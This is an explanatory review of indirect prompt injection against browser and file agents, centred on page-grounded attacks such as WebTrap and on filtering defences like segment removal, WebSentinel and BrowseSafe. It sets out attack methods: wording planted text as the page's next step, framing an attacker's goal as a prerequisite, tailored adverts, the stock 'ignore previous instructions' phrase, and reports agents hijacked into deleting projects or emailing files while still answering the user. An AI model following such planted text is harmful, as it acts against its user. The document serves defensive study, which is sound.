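# Prompt injections that borrow a page's own content to mislead web agents

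## What a web agent reads and how planted text reaches it

A web agent is a language-model system that carries out a user's request by operating a browser or a file system. It reads pages and folders, clicks, types and opens files. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source BrowserUse. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write instructions into a page in the hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the model will find it instead of typing to the model directly.

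*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and tested it on real products. Instructions hidden from human visitors on a web page affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the assistant beside that page in the Edge browser. Bing Chat could mostly just mislead its user, but an agent with a logged-in browser can also delete, buy, send and publish.

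Planted text can be generic, or it can borrow the titles, links, URLs, file names or README lines around it so that its instruction looks like the page's own next step. Whether this borrowing helps an attacker depends on what page content reaches the model and in what form.

### The agent loop

An agent works step by step. At each step the model receives an input and chooses one action, the browser carries the action out, and the result becomes part of the next input. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap*, a study of attacks on browser agents, write the input at step t as

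x_t = (g_u, h_{t−1}, o_t)

Here g_u is the user goal, the user's original request, which stays the same throughout. The history h_{t−1} contains the observations, actions and the model's intermediate reasoning accumulated up to the previous step. The observation o_t is what the software around the model presents to it at the current step. Given these inputs, the model's policy π_θ, with parameters θ, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its next action a_t from that distribution.

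Suppose a user asks when the town library closes on Saturdays. At the first step, the history is empty, the observation is the library's home page, and the model clicks the link to the visitor page. At the second step, the observation is the visitor page, and the history holds the home page and the click. After ten steps, the input may contain one sentence from the user and ten pages that other people wrote.

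### What one observation contains

The library's visitor page has a title, an address, a paragraph about parking, a link to the holiday calendar and a button for the newsletter. Two visitor comments appear below these, one complaining about the bicycle racks.

An agent seldom receives a page as a person sees it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, describes the common alternatives. Many agents read an accessibility tree, the browser's structured text summary of a page's headings, links, buttons and fields. Each element in the tree has a number, which the model uses to act on it, as in "click element 20". Some set-ups add a screenshot with the same numbers drawn on it. Others supply only screenshots, and the model responds with mouse coordinates. In all of these set-ups, the librarian's paragraph and the visitor's complaint arrive in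 the same input. The layout may hint at who wrote which, but the agent gets no reliable indication of authorship.

A folder gives the agent less information. An agent looking for the current programme of a choir's spring concert, for example, might see only the folder's path, the names of two text files and a subfolder of old drafts, and a README with a note on which file is up to date. Whoever saved each file chose its name, and whoever last edited the README wrote the note.

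Pages and folders are full of legitimate directions, and an agent's job consists largely of following them. It has to rely on a README to learn which file is current and on a link's label to find the holiday calendar. An agent that refused all such guidance would be useless.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary

The standard remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a careless program runs them. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model takes in one sequence of text and predicts what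 comes next, without separating "data" from "instruction". Training a model to favour the user's words, or marking the untrusted parts, tries to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI wrote much the same in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

One can measure how much of a boundary a given model has. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model g as a function of two arguments, an instruction and some data, and define its separation score as

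sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where s is a task, d is the material to work on, and x is a short extra command, the probe. D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs lie, and E averages over many examples. The formula compares the model's behaviour when the probe sits in the data with its behaviour when the probe sits in the instruction. A model that simply joined its two arguments together would score zero.

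For real models the researchers used a test that was easier to run. For instance, they asked a model to classify the sentiment of a passage that also contained a request for the name of a group of crows. If the answer included the word "murder", the model had followed the request in the passage. Across 9,160 such items no model achieved high separation, and neither careful prompting nor further training fixed this without making the models less useful. These were models from 2024 or earlier answering single questions, so the scores are out of date. The planted requests were also harmless, and no attacker had tried to make them persuasive.

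*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) may help explain why wording matters so much. Developers wrap each stretch of a model's input in tags that mark its role: system, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Web pages usually arrive as tool output, which the model should use as information but never follow as instructions. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tags' effects. They then tested text whose style clashed with its tag. In one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85%, inside user tags. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The agent results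 show a correlation, but they fit the view that a model identifies the source of text largely by its style.

### Why planted text outlasts the page

A page's text can stay in the agent's input after the page is closed. In the formula, o_t becomes part of the history at the next step, and Liu and colleagues note that injected instructions stay in the agent's context this way. An instruction read at step 3 can therefore still compete with the user's goal at step 9, even if the page open at step 9 contains no planted text.

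How long planted text stays in view depends on how much history the agent keeps. Among the agents that Evtimov and colleagues tested, Anthropic's reference implementation for computer use kept the last ten screenshots and everything the model had written. A tool-calling agent kept at most three past observations. The basic agent from VisualWebArena, a sandbox of copied websites, kept no history and saw only the current page, its address and the user's request. Even without history, an agent can still see planted text after leaving a page, because the researchers found that wording in a link's address stayed in view after the click. If an agent keeps its own notes, a model that has accepted a planted instruction may also repeat it there, where it can remain after the original screenshot is gone.

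### Who can plant text

An attacker can plant text on a page without breaking into the site. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, a system for automated attack testing, assume an attacker with an ordinary account who can fill in comments, form fields, profile pages and messages. On a shopping site, sellers write the product descriptions and customers write the reviews. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, limit their attackers to product descriptions and reviews because no real reviewer or seller can rewrite the platform's code or the agent's system prompt. On a code-hosting site, anyone may be able to open an issue, and a contributor whose change the maintainers accept can alter a README or name a file.

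Site owners control everything on their pages, and they account for most of the planted text that researchers have found. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from a public web archive and confirmed 12,075 injections. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% were in third-party material hosted by the site, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in users' comments and similar posts. Many operators were acting defensively, for example to detect AI bots or discourage them from taking content. Roughly 70% of the injections in the full collection, which also drew on two other search services, were in parts of the HTML or the server's response that a browser never displays, so an agent working from screenshots would not see them.

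Advertisers are another plausible source of planted text, since their ads put outside text on other people's pages. The classification by Khodayari and colleagues has no separate category for advertisers, and the count doesn't show how often they plant text.

### From stock phrases to text written for one page

Early injections were blunt commands, typically telling the model to "ignore previous instructions" and do something else, and an attacker could paste them anywhere. Searches still find mostly this kind. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of their cases, but their method favoured this result because they looked for 3,963 known phrases and variants of them. An instruction phrased as an ordinary remark about the page it appears on would contain none of these.

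According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a direct command inserted into a Wikipedia article could once mislead an AI agent, because models had no training against it. As models learned to resist such commands, the most effective real attacks began to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, succeeded in half of OpenAI's tests.

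Planted text written for a specific page is plausible because it refers to what is on that page. On the library's visitor page, a planted comment might mention the holiday calendar by name and present the newsletter form as the way to reach it. The comment would contain no alarming words, and everything it mentioned would be on the page. The WebTrap attack uses this technique, called page grounding, to reinforce its core design, which presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. Page grounding also makes planted text harder for a filter to recognise before the agent reads it.

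Syros and colleagues built a system that automatically fits planted text to a page. It records an agent doing a harmless task, ranks the page elements that matter most to the agent, and then writes and revises text for that context. The system found 44 working attacks across four web applications, but that count doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

### WASP and the four measures

Many later experiments take their tasks from WASP, which Evtimov and colleagues built inside VisualWebArena. It uses working copies of GitLab, a code-hosting site, and Reddit, a discussion forum, so no real user is at risk. The attacker can open an issue or write a post or comment, but cannot change the page layout, create pop-ups, edit what others have written, or access the agent's internals.

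WASP has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, including deleting a project, adding an outsider as its owner and changing the email address on an account. The researchers checked by hand that each goal was achievable. They paired every goal with two simple user requests, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and delivered each pairing both as plain text and through a link's address, for a total of 84 cases. The wording came from fixed, urgent-sounding templates, so WASP in its original form provides little evidence about page grounding. Its results do hint that fit matters, since the share of cases in which the planted text diverted GPT-4o fell from 22.6% to 7.1% when the text no longer mentioned the user's task.

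Experiments of this kind report four numbers:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of user tasks that it completes with planted text present.
- **Intermediate attack success** is the share of test cases in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker goal at any step.
- **End-to-end attack success** is the share of test cases in which it completes the whole attacker goal.

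Suppose the library agent does its task ten times on a clean site and finds the closing time in nine runs. Its benign utility is therefore 90%. Someone then plants a comment meant to make the agent open the newsletter page and submit the form, and the agent does its task ten more times.

| What the agent does | Runs | Starts attacker goal | Completes attacker goal | Completes user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
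| Passes over the comment and finds the closing time | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Opens the newsletter page, then gets stuck | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Submits the form and stops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Submits the form, then finds the closing time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Intermediate success is 60%, end-to-end success is 20% and utility under attack is 50%. The last single run counts as a success for both the attacker and the user, and the user would see a correct answer and suspect nothing. Wang and colleagues call this outcome "stealthy parasitism".

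WASP's main finding was that agents started on the attacker's goal more often than they finished it. Across the configurations tested, they started in between 16% and 86% of cases and finished in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both, even though it was trained to rank instructions by source and received page content only in the lowest-ranked messages. Hijacked agents often made mistakes, such as clicking the wrong element or drifting back to the user's request. The researchers called this "security through incompetence" and expected it to weaken as agents improved. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their low completion rates are poor evidence about current models.

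The measures also differ in reliability. WASP uses fixed rules to judge end-to-end success and completion of the user's task from the site's final state, such as whether a project has been deleted. For intermediate success, a second language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the agent strayed, which leaves more room for error.

Utility figures also need a baseline from comparable tasks. In WASP, GPT-4o completed 19% of the clean tasks and 82% of the user tasks under attack, but only because the clean tasks came from an older and much harder set. A defence's attack figures mean little without its utility figures, because an agent that stops at the first sign of trouble scores zero on both attack measures while doing nothing for its user.

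## The case that wording taken from the page makes planted instructions believable

Liu and colleagues argue in their WebTrap study that fixed wording, such as WASP's templates, makes an attack easier to resist. A blunt command looks out of place on a page about parking and opening hours, and a model that has learned to distrust outside commands can reject it for that reason alone. An explanation that cites only what is visible on the page looks like help with navigation, so an agent that rejected it because of its wording would have to reject genuine directions too.

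An agent has no reliable record of who wrote the text it reads, so it has to judge each instruction by its content and style. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that style strongly affects this judgment. Developers often give agents a standing warning to ignore instructions found in pages, but the warning helps only when the agent can tell that a sentence is an outside instruction. There are few signs of this when the sentence shares the subject, vocabulary and tone of the text around it. If this is right, an attacker who keeps the same goal and only rewords the instruction to fit the page should succeed more often.

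### The rule behind page grounding

Liu and colleagues turn page grounding into a constraint on one part of the planted text, the "local rationale" B, which gives the agent a reason for its next move. The constraint is

Ref(B) ⊆ o(pos(z))

Here z is the whole planted text, pos(z) is the page or folder where the attacker puts it, and o(pos(z)) is the original observation, meaning everything visible there before any tampering. Ref(B) is the set of details that the rationale uses, and the subset sign means that all of them must already be in that observation. On a museum's visitor page with a link to the café, the rationale could mention the café link but not a members' lounge that appears only on another page. It also cannot cite another planted notice as evidence, because the original observation contains no planted text.

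The rule restricts what the rationale mentions but does not make it true, so a notice can name two real links and invent a connection between them. In the samples Liu and colleagues publish, the page and button names come from the test site, but the reasons for the detour, such as an alleged safety update, do not. The rule also does not cover the rest of the planted text, which directs the agent to its next stop and ties the attacker's goal to the user's.

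### What each visible element lends

Suppose a small museum has a public website and a shared folder of exhibition papers. Visitors can comment on some web pages, and several volunteers can save files to the folder. A user asks an agent which evening the museum stays open late.

According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a study of planted instructions in agents that act on their own initiative, a page's author has the authority to decide what the page contains but not to redefine the user's task. This limit applies to every element the agent encounters.

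A comment that repeats the page's title appears to concern that page and its readers, whereas a stock command pasted across many sites has no connection with any of them. But anyone can copy a title, so repeating it shows only that the writer has seen the page.

A planted notice can borrow facts from the page's body text. If a museum's page says it usually closes at five o'clock, the notice can open by repeating that time, which the agent can confirm a few lines higher up. That may make the notice's next claim easier to accept, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true or that the museum's staff wrote the notice.

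When a notice mentions the café menu, the agent can find a link with that label in its accessibility tree and click it at once. The notice therefore describes the page accurately, but the link's existence does not show that the café menu is relevant to opening hours.

A URL is better evidence of origin than the other elements because its domain identifies the site that served the page. The path after the domain is weaker evidence, since whoever runs the site can choose any path, including one ending in "visit/hours" that suggests official guidance. A stranger's comment on the museum's page is also served under the museum's domain, so a correct address does not show who wrote the comment.

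A directory called "approved" suggests that someone has checked its contents, and a file name ending in "final" suggests that the other versions are out of date. An agent may choose a file because of these names before opening any. But anyone with permission to save files there could have chosen the names, so they don't guarantee what the files contain or that anyone approved them.

A README is the hardest case because its purpose is to give directions. A planted instruction to open an unrelated folder first would sit among useful directions and could match their tone. The README's author may tell readers how to use the folder, but has no authority over what the agent does with the user's email or accounts.

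Liu and colleagues list all these elements as material for page grounding but do not measure their effects one by one, so the credibility that each one adds has to be inferred. Elements do differ in how much they matter to an agent, and MUZZLE, the system built by Syros and colleagues, ranks them partly by how visible each one was to the agent. On the code-hosting application Gitea, comments on issues worked better than issue titles or descriptions for planting text. According to the researchers, this is because an ordinary user can add a comment without opening a new issue, which might attract scrutiny. The result therefore concerns ease of access and does not show which element an agent finds most credible.

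### A notice on the museum's site

A planted comment at the foot of the museum's visitor page might mention the page's title, correctly give the usual closing time and name the café link. It might then claim that the late evening follows the café's timetable and advise readers to check the café menu before the opening-hours page. The detour takes one click and does no harm.

| What the comment does | What the agent can confirm | What a defender should notice |
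|---|---|---|
| Repeats the page's title | The title matches | Any visitor could have copied it |
| Gives the usual closing time | The same time appears in the page's text | A true statement does not vouch for the one after it |
| Names the café link | The link exists and works | A link to the opening hours is on the same page |
| Ties the late evening to the café's timetable | Nothing | The request depends on this claim |
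| Puts the café menu before the opening hours | Nothing | The user did not ask for this order |
| Sends the agent on to the opening hours | That page answers the user's question | The user gets a correct answer and has no reason to check the steps |

The agent can confirm the comment's incidental details but has no support for its claim that the late opening depends on the café. If the agent trusted the comment because most of its details matched the page, it would make the detour to the café menu. It could avoid this by asking whether the user's question requires the menu. That check isn't decisive, because some museums do open late only when the café does, and a staff member might post the same advice in the same words.

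A stock command in the same comment box would have none of these matches, so the agent would see an instruction unrelated to the museum or the user's question.

### From abrupt commands to helpful advice

Researchers had tried to make planted text less conspicuous before WebTrap. *TopicAttack* (2025) points out that an instruction to write a coffee advert, placed in an article about Jacksonville, is unrelated to what the model is reading. The model often continues with the user's question, particularly if it has been trained against such attacks. The proposed attack inserts an invented conversation between a user and an assistant, which starts on the document's subject and moves to the attacker's over five exchanges. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's question, because a document retrieved for a question is usually related to it.

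The attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 78.63% of 510 test cases where the planted text tried to trigger a harmful tool call, such as a money transfer, while the best older method succeeded in 55.69%. The advantage disappeared on some models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, followed the bare instruction 97.06% of the time and the gradual version 95.69%, so smooth wording had little room to raise the success rate.

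Training against planted instructions made the difference much larger. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the user's instruction to a planted one. Across 900 questions on a SecAlign-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the older methods succeeded less than 5% of the time, while the gradual conversation succeeded 90.67% of the time. The argument for blending in predicts this result, because the model had learned to reject text that the gradual conversation did not resemble. But on the slightly older Llama 3 8B with the same training, the gradual conversation succeeded only 0.44% of the time.

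*TopicAttack* investigates the cause inside the models. The gradual conversation lowered the planted instruction's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected text is given the words around it. It also produced the highest ratio of attention on the planted instruction to attention on the user's, and attacks with a higher ratio succeeded more often. Both findings are correlations, and the attack had other components, including a closing reminder to follow only the planted instruction. Removing this reminder cut success from 72.67% to 46.78% in a test where the defender repeated the user's request at the end of the input. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on long browsing tasks, it almost never completed the attacker's goal.

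Planted text doesn't need to change the subject if it is written as advice on the user's own task. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) call this a "task-aligned" injection and test it on four agents, including BrowserUse and OpenAI's Operator. In one demonstration, a comment on a city guide they had built claimed that the page was out of date and pointed to a replacement, and Operator left the guide for the BBC's website. They note that models could correctly identify the kind of page they were reading and still not notice that visiting an unrelated news site made no sense there.

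The researchers ran BrowserUse with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20 times for each combination of attack and model. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, so agents of that period readily followed advice worded as part of the task. How much that wording contributed is unclear, because the researchers did not test blunt commands for comparison and sometimes reworded a message before it worked. GPT-4o was also particularly responsive to text that imitated a system notice.

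Shapira and colleagues report that Operator gave fewer warnings and asked for confirmation less often when planted instructions were worded as recommendations rather than commands, though they give no counts. This suggests that its safeguards reacted more strongly to instructions phrased as orders. The researchers also found it much harder to make Operator post a comment without asking first, unless the user had told it to handle the whole job unattended.

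### The attacker's goal as a step in the user's task

Page grounding explains why an agent might accept a direction. WebTrap also needs the agent to carry out the attacker's goal without treating it as a rival to the user's, and then to resume the original task. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing-style attacks on web agents, distinguishes cases in which an attacker redirects the agent away from its task from cases in which the planted content becomes part of an otherwise normal sequence of steps. WebTrap belongs to the latter kind. Liu and colleagues write the relation it claims as

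Prereq(g_a ≺ ĝ_u)

where g_a is the attacker's goal, ĝ_u is the attacker's approximation of the user's goal, and ≺ means "comes before". The approximation can be very coarse. In WebTrap it is simply some navigation task, which covers almost anything a person might ask a browsing agent to do. The planted text may add steps or change their order, but it may not replace the user's task.

Presenting a detour as a necessary step in the user's task defeats a natural safety check. If the agent asks itself whether it is still working for the user, the answer appears to be yes at every step, because the user's request remains its final aim. The detour is unnecessary, but an agent new to the site may have no independent way to know which steps the site requires.

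Adverts provide the clearest test of this framing. An advertiser cannot run code on the host page, and does not know which agent will read the advert or what its user wants. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested adverts under these limits on copies of websites with 72 user tasks, and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the advert. Their basic advert was worded as an obstacle the agent had to clear to reach the content it needed. They then tested other wording in the same place, with agents that received both the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

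| Advert text | GPT-4o clicked | Claude 3.7 clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee advert | 0% | 0% |
| Command to disregard earlier instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Virus warning | 20.83% | 1.39% |
| Guess at the user's request | 4.17% | 3.24% |
| Click presented as necessary for the task | 93.51% | 66.67% |

The advert did not lower GPT-4o's task completion rate, which was 45.83% with the advert and 44.90% without it, because an agent can usually return to the user's task after a stray click.

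The researchers then tailored the advert to its site. A model inspected the homepage, inferred what visitors were likely to want, and rewrote the text to match. For Claude 3.7, clicks rose from 37.92% to 63.89% when it read only the accessibility tree, and from 66.67% to 77.32% when it also had a screenshot. GPT-4o, already at 93.51% with both inputs, rose to 94.90%. In these results, the claim of necessity accounted for most of the clicks, and tailoring the text helped most where that claim alone had drawn the fewest.

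AdInject's adverts were less closely tied to the page than WebTrap's rule requires, because the guesses came from the homepage and not from the page where the advert appeared. Size also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues halved a pop-up from about 8% of the screen to 4%, clicks fell from 93.99% to 37.96% in a set-up where the agent worked from numbered screenshots. A click is only the first step in an attack, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

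### What WebTrap measured

Before building the full attack, Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent could take a detour and return. They planted a plain request in a simulated website, asking the agent either to visit one page or to follow a path of several pages, and then continue. They ran each version 50 times at each of two depths. Some agents made the detour and returned in every setting, although longer detours succeeded less often.

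The main experiments used simulated websites and folders, each divided into a user area and a restricted area joined by a single connection. In the user area, the agent had to find a particular page or file, such as a travel site's page about guests' dietary needs, and answer a question about it. The attacker wanted the agent to act in the restricted area. In the web cases, this area was a simplified copy of GitLab or Reddit with tasks adapted from WASP, such as creating an access token. In the folder cases, it held sensitive files that the agent had to find and email out. The researchers simplified these operations so that an agent would not appear safe merely because it lacked the skill to complete them.

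There were 24 GitLab cases, 18 Reddit cases and 20 file cases. The attacker knew the layout of the user area and could see the entrance to the restricted area, but did not know what was inside it or the user's exact task. The attacker could plant text in at most three places. The earliest text did not mention the attacker's goal, and later text presented that goal as a prerequisite.

A full success had to satisfy a strict condition:

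H(τ) = 1[ ∃ t₁ < t₂ < t₃ : v_{0:t₁}, v_{t₂:t₃} ⊆ V_U, v_{t₁:t₂} ∩ V_R ≠ ∅, C_{g_u}(τ) = 1, C_{g_a}(τ_{t₁:t₂}) = 1 ]

Here τ is one complete run and v stands for the pages or folders visited in it. V_U is the user area, V_R is the restricted area, and C equals 1 when the agent completes the goal named beside it. H therefore equals 1 only if the agent starts in the user area, enters the restricted area, completes the attacker's goal there, returns, and completes the user's task.

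The results below come from a single run of each case, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the target model. Long, medium and short web tasks required 10, 8 and 6 forward steps through the user area.

| Setting | End-to-end attack success | Intermediate attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, long | 66.67% | 95.83% | 95.83% | 75.00% |
| GitLab, medium | 58.33% | 87.50% | 91.67% | 41.67% |
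| GitLab, short | 50.00% | 75.00% | 100.00% | 91.67% |
| Files | 25.00% | 40.00% | 95.00% | 40.00% |

Liu and colleagues ran each of the 42 long web cases three times, for 126 runs. With WebTrap, the agent completed both the user's goal and the attacker's in 60 runs (47.62%), and a user who judged it by its answer would have noticed nothing wrong. In another 12 runs, it completed only the attacker's goal. The best competing attack, a WASP template written with knowledge of the user's exact task, achieved both goals in 17.46% of runs.

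The concealment was much less reliable elsewhere. On medium GitLab tasks, the agent completed the user's task less than half as often under attack, and across all medium web runs it completed both goals only 23.81% of the time. The samples are also small. The gap between long and short GitLab tasks is four cases, and the 25% success rate on files is five of 20 cases. When the researchers allowed three attempts at each file case, success rose to 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 74%.

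Liu and colleagues attribute the higher success on longer tasks partly to momentum. In the folder setting, they gave agents histories of different lengths and found that agents deeper in the folder were generally more likely to continue along their existing path, whether it was right or wrong. With depth, agents on the right path became worse at recognising that it was right, but agents on a wrong branch became better at spotting the error because the file names were more specific. Momentum may therefore help an attacker less where the surroundings make an error obvious.

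WebTrap's headline figures measure the combined effect of several techniques. Besides grounding its text in the page, WebTrap spreads that text over several pages, claims that the attacker's goal is a prerequisite, and adopts the tone of an official notice. The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, took out the planted notices one at a time but never removed only the page grounding. Liu and colleagues also accept that the attack may work less well where an attacker cannot leave lasting text along the agent's route, or cannot see enough of the site's layout to steer the agent to the entrance.

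## The case that filtering what the agent reads can stop them

Planted text can mislead an agent only if it reaches the agent. A security filter is a separate program between the browser and the agent's model that looks for planted instructions in each observation and removes them. The filter doesn't have to find the museum's opening hours or choose a link, so a planted notice that poses as the next step towards the opening hours is less likely to mislead it.

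An experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, supports this separation of jobs by showing that models can often recognise planted text when that is all they have to do. They gave fifteen language models the same tampered pages in two tests, one asking the models to look for injections and the other asking them to complete a user's task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had flagged that page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the injection in one test and followed it in the other on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.59%.

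Other developers trim pages to save money or to help the agent focus. Their relevance filters keep only what seems useful for the user's task, which can remove planted text as a side effect.

### Cutting out planted sentences

The simplest security filter is segment removal, which Liu and colleagues later set against WebTrap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

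1. A detector, which is a small language model trained on clean and tampered documents, reads the whole document and classifies it.
2. If the verdict is "clean", the document goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter splits it into sentences.
3. The same detector classifies each sentence on its own.
4. The filter discards the sentences that the detector flagged and joins the rest together.

In this gated version, the filter splits a document into segments only after the detector has flagged the document as a whole. A direct version skips that first check and judges every segment of every page.

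The gated version fails if the detector errs at either stage. If it recognises 90% of tampered pages and then finds 90% of the planted sentences in them, it removes about 81% of planted sentences. The direct version would remove 90%, but it puts clean pages at greater risk. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments and makes each mistake independently. A page with n segments then loses at least one harmless segment with probability

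1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 100, that is about 63%, and the missing segment might be the link the agent needed.

Chen and colleagues tested the gated version on 900 passages from each of two sets of reading questions. They inserted instructions that served phishing, advertising or propaganda at the start, middle or end of a passage. Existing detectors did poorly. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, never recognised more than 39.11% of any type of tampered passage. A detector they trained, based on the small model DeBERTa, recognised an average of 99.12%.

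DeBERTa did worse on single sentences than on whole passages, removing 84.66% of plain instructions at the start of a passage and 89.66% at the end. Qwen2-1.5B, another trained detector, was slightly worse than DeBERTa on whole passages but removed 94.66% to 98.88% of planted sentences across all positions and wordings, so the passage and sentence stages may need different models.

DeBERTa's removal rate rose to 100% when the planted text included an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The extra phrase was meant to strengthen the attack, but it made the text easier to find. A page-grounded notice contains no such phrase. A sentence claiming that a museum's late evening follows the café's timetable looks like information about the museum when read alone.

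The gate also raised false alarms on unfamiliar material. After training on one question set, DeBERTa flagged none of that set's clean passages but 12.44% of the clean passages from the other. This did little harm, because the sentence-by-sentence check usually kept the important text. Llama 3.1 answered 80.00% of questions correctly with the filter and 80.11% without it. That is an advantage of removing segments instead of whole documents. Question answering is a lenient test, though, because a model can often answer without one sentence of the passage, while an agent can't click a link that the filter has deleted.

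### Judging text against the page around it

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filters a page's HTML in two steps and keeps the context that sentence-by-sentence removal throws away.

It begins by extracting "segments of interest", the places where known attacks put their text. The eight types are comments, GitLab issues, emails, chat messages, forms, pop-ups, duplicated page elements and code that alters the page's pixels. Simple searches for code patterns find seven of these. Pop-ups vary too much, so a language model looks for them. On a set of pages with harmless pop-ups, pattern searches found 1% of the pop-ups, and the model found all of them once the researchers gave it detailed instructions.

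A language model then judges each segment beside a trimmed copy of its page. If the segment is a comment, the copy keeps the main post and the chain of replies around it but drops unrelated discussion. The model works through a list of checks:

- whether the segment copies the identifier of another element
- whether it repeats a function that the page already provides
- whether it pressures or misleads the reader
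- whether it collects sensitive data

The filter applies further checks to particular types of content, such as pop-ups that force the reader to leave the site. If it finds even one bad segment, it marks the whole page as tampered and reports which segment is bad.

Wang and colleagues' filter looks largely for segments that are "semantically or functionally inconsistent with the webpage's legitimate purpose". Page grounding is designed to remove that inconsistency. The planted comment about the museum's café copies no identifier, applies no pressure and requests no personal data. The check for misleading guidance has the best chance of catching it, because it covers claims made without justification. But the model would have to treat a visitor's unsupported remark as a sign of attack, and many honest comments are unsupported too.

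Wang and colleagues tested the WebSentinel filter on 3,698 tampered pages from five published attacks and 1,252 clean pages. They report that it classified 99.1% correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best earlier method. Without the surrounding page as context, the share of tampered pages it missed rose from 1.2% to 49.7% in one set, and the share of clean pages it flagged rose from 1.3% to 54.8% in another. However, the tampered pages in that comparison came from an attack that adds forms and duplicated elements to collect personal data, and a model can recognise a duplicate only if it sees the original. The same attack supplied more than two thirds of all the tampered pages. WASP, which uses urgent templates, supplied 84, and WebSentinel caught all of them.

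The researchers also tried an attack that revises its text to evade defences. With up to 20 rounds of revision, the share of tampered pages that WebSentinel missed rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%, while the attack's success rate against the agent fell from 64% to 6%. They explain that the text had to become less harmful to pass the checks. The agent in this test read one page and took one action, so the result doesn't cover instructions spread over several pages, each harmless by itself. The eight segment types also leave out ordinary paragraphs, product descriptions, file names and READMEs, so an instruction in any of these would never reach the second step.

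### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Clean pages also contain commands, and their code includes hidden text for screen readers and hidden fields for security tokens. A detector that learns to treat commands or hidden text as signs of attack will flag much of the ordinary web.

In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built 14,719 test pages by anonymising text from real websites and wrapping it in HTML in eight styles. They added harmless elements that resemble injections to both clean and tampered pages, so that a detector could not tell the two apart by hidden fields or similar features. In the tampered pages, they either hid an instruction in the code or had a language model work it into a visible paragraph, list or footer, using the page's own terms. Detectors averaged 90.2% accuracy on pages without these elements and 81.2% on pages with three.

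Zhang and colleagues also compared three styles of wording, averaging the results of more than 20 detectors.

| Style | Wording | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Direct commands and stock attack phrases | 84.9% |
| Indirect | An instruction presented as normal procedure | 77.1% |
| Stealth | Text that blends in and avoids typical attack words | 74.6% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of tampered pages that a detector flags and the share of clean pages that it lets through, so guessing scores 50%. False alarms can't be divided by injection style, because clean pages contain no injection. Stealthy wording reduced the detectors' lead over guessing by more than a quarter, but they still did much better than chance.

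The stealth style is the closest of the three to page grounding, but it may be easier to catch. According to Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the attacks in their collection aim to send data somewhere it shouldn't go. Even when the text reads smoothly, it often contains an outside address that imitates the site's own. A detector can't use this clue when a notice refers only to links already on the page.

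The researchers then trained their own detector. It caught 84.1% of the tampered pages, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct, with a threshold meant to keep false alarms near 1%. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was about 0.90. F1 fell to 0.788 when they tested the detector on page positions left out of its training. It did better on unfamiliar websites, with an F1 of 0.935. Filter builders therefore have to anticipate where attackers will put their text as well as how they will word it.

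BrowseSafe divides a long page into chunks and checks them in parallel. If any chunk looks malicious, the agent receives a short notice in place of the entire page. This protects the agent from any planted text that the detector missed elsewhere on the page. But a stranger who posts an obvious attack in a comment box could stop agents from reading the museum's opening hours.

### Injections from live pages

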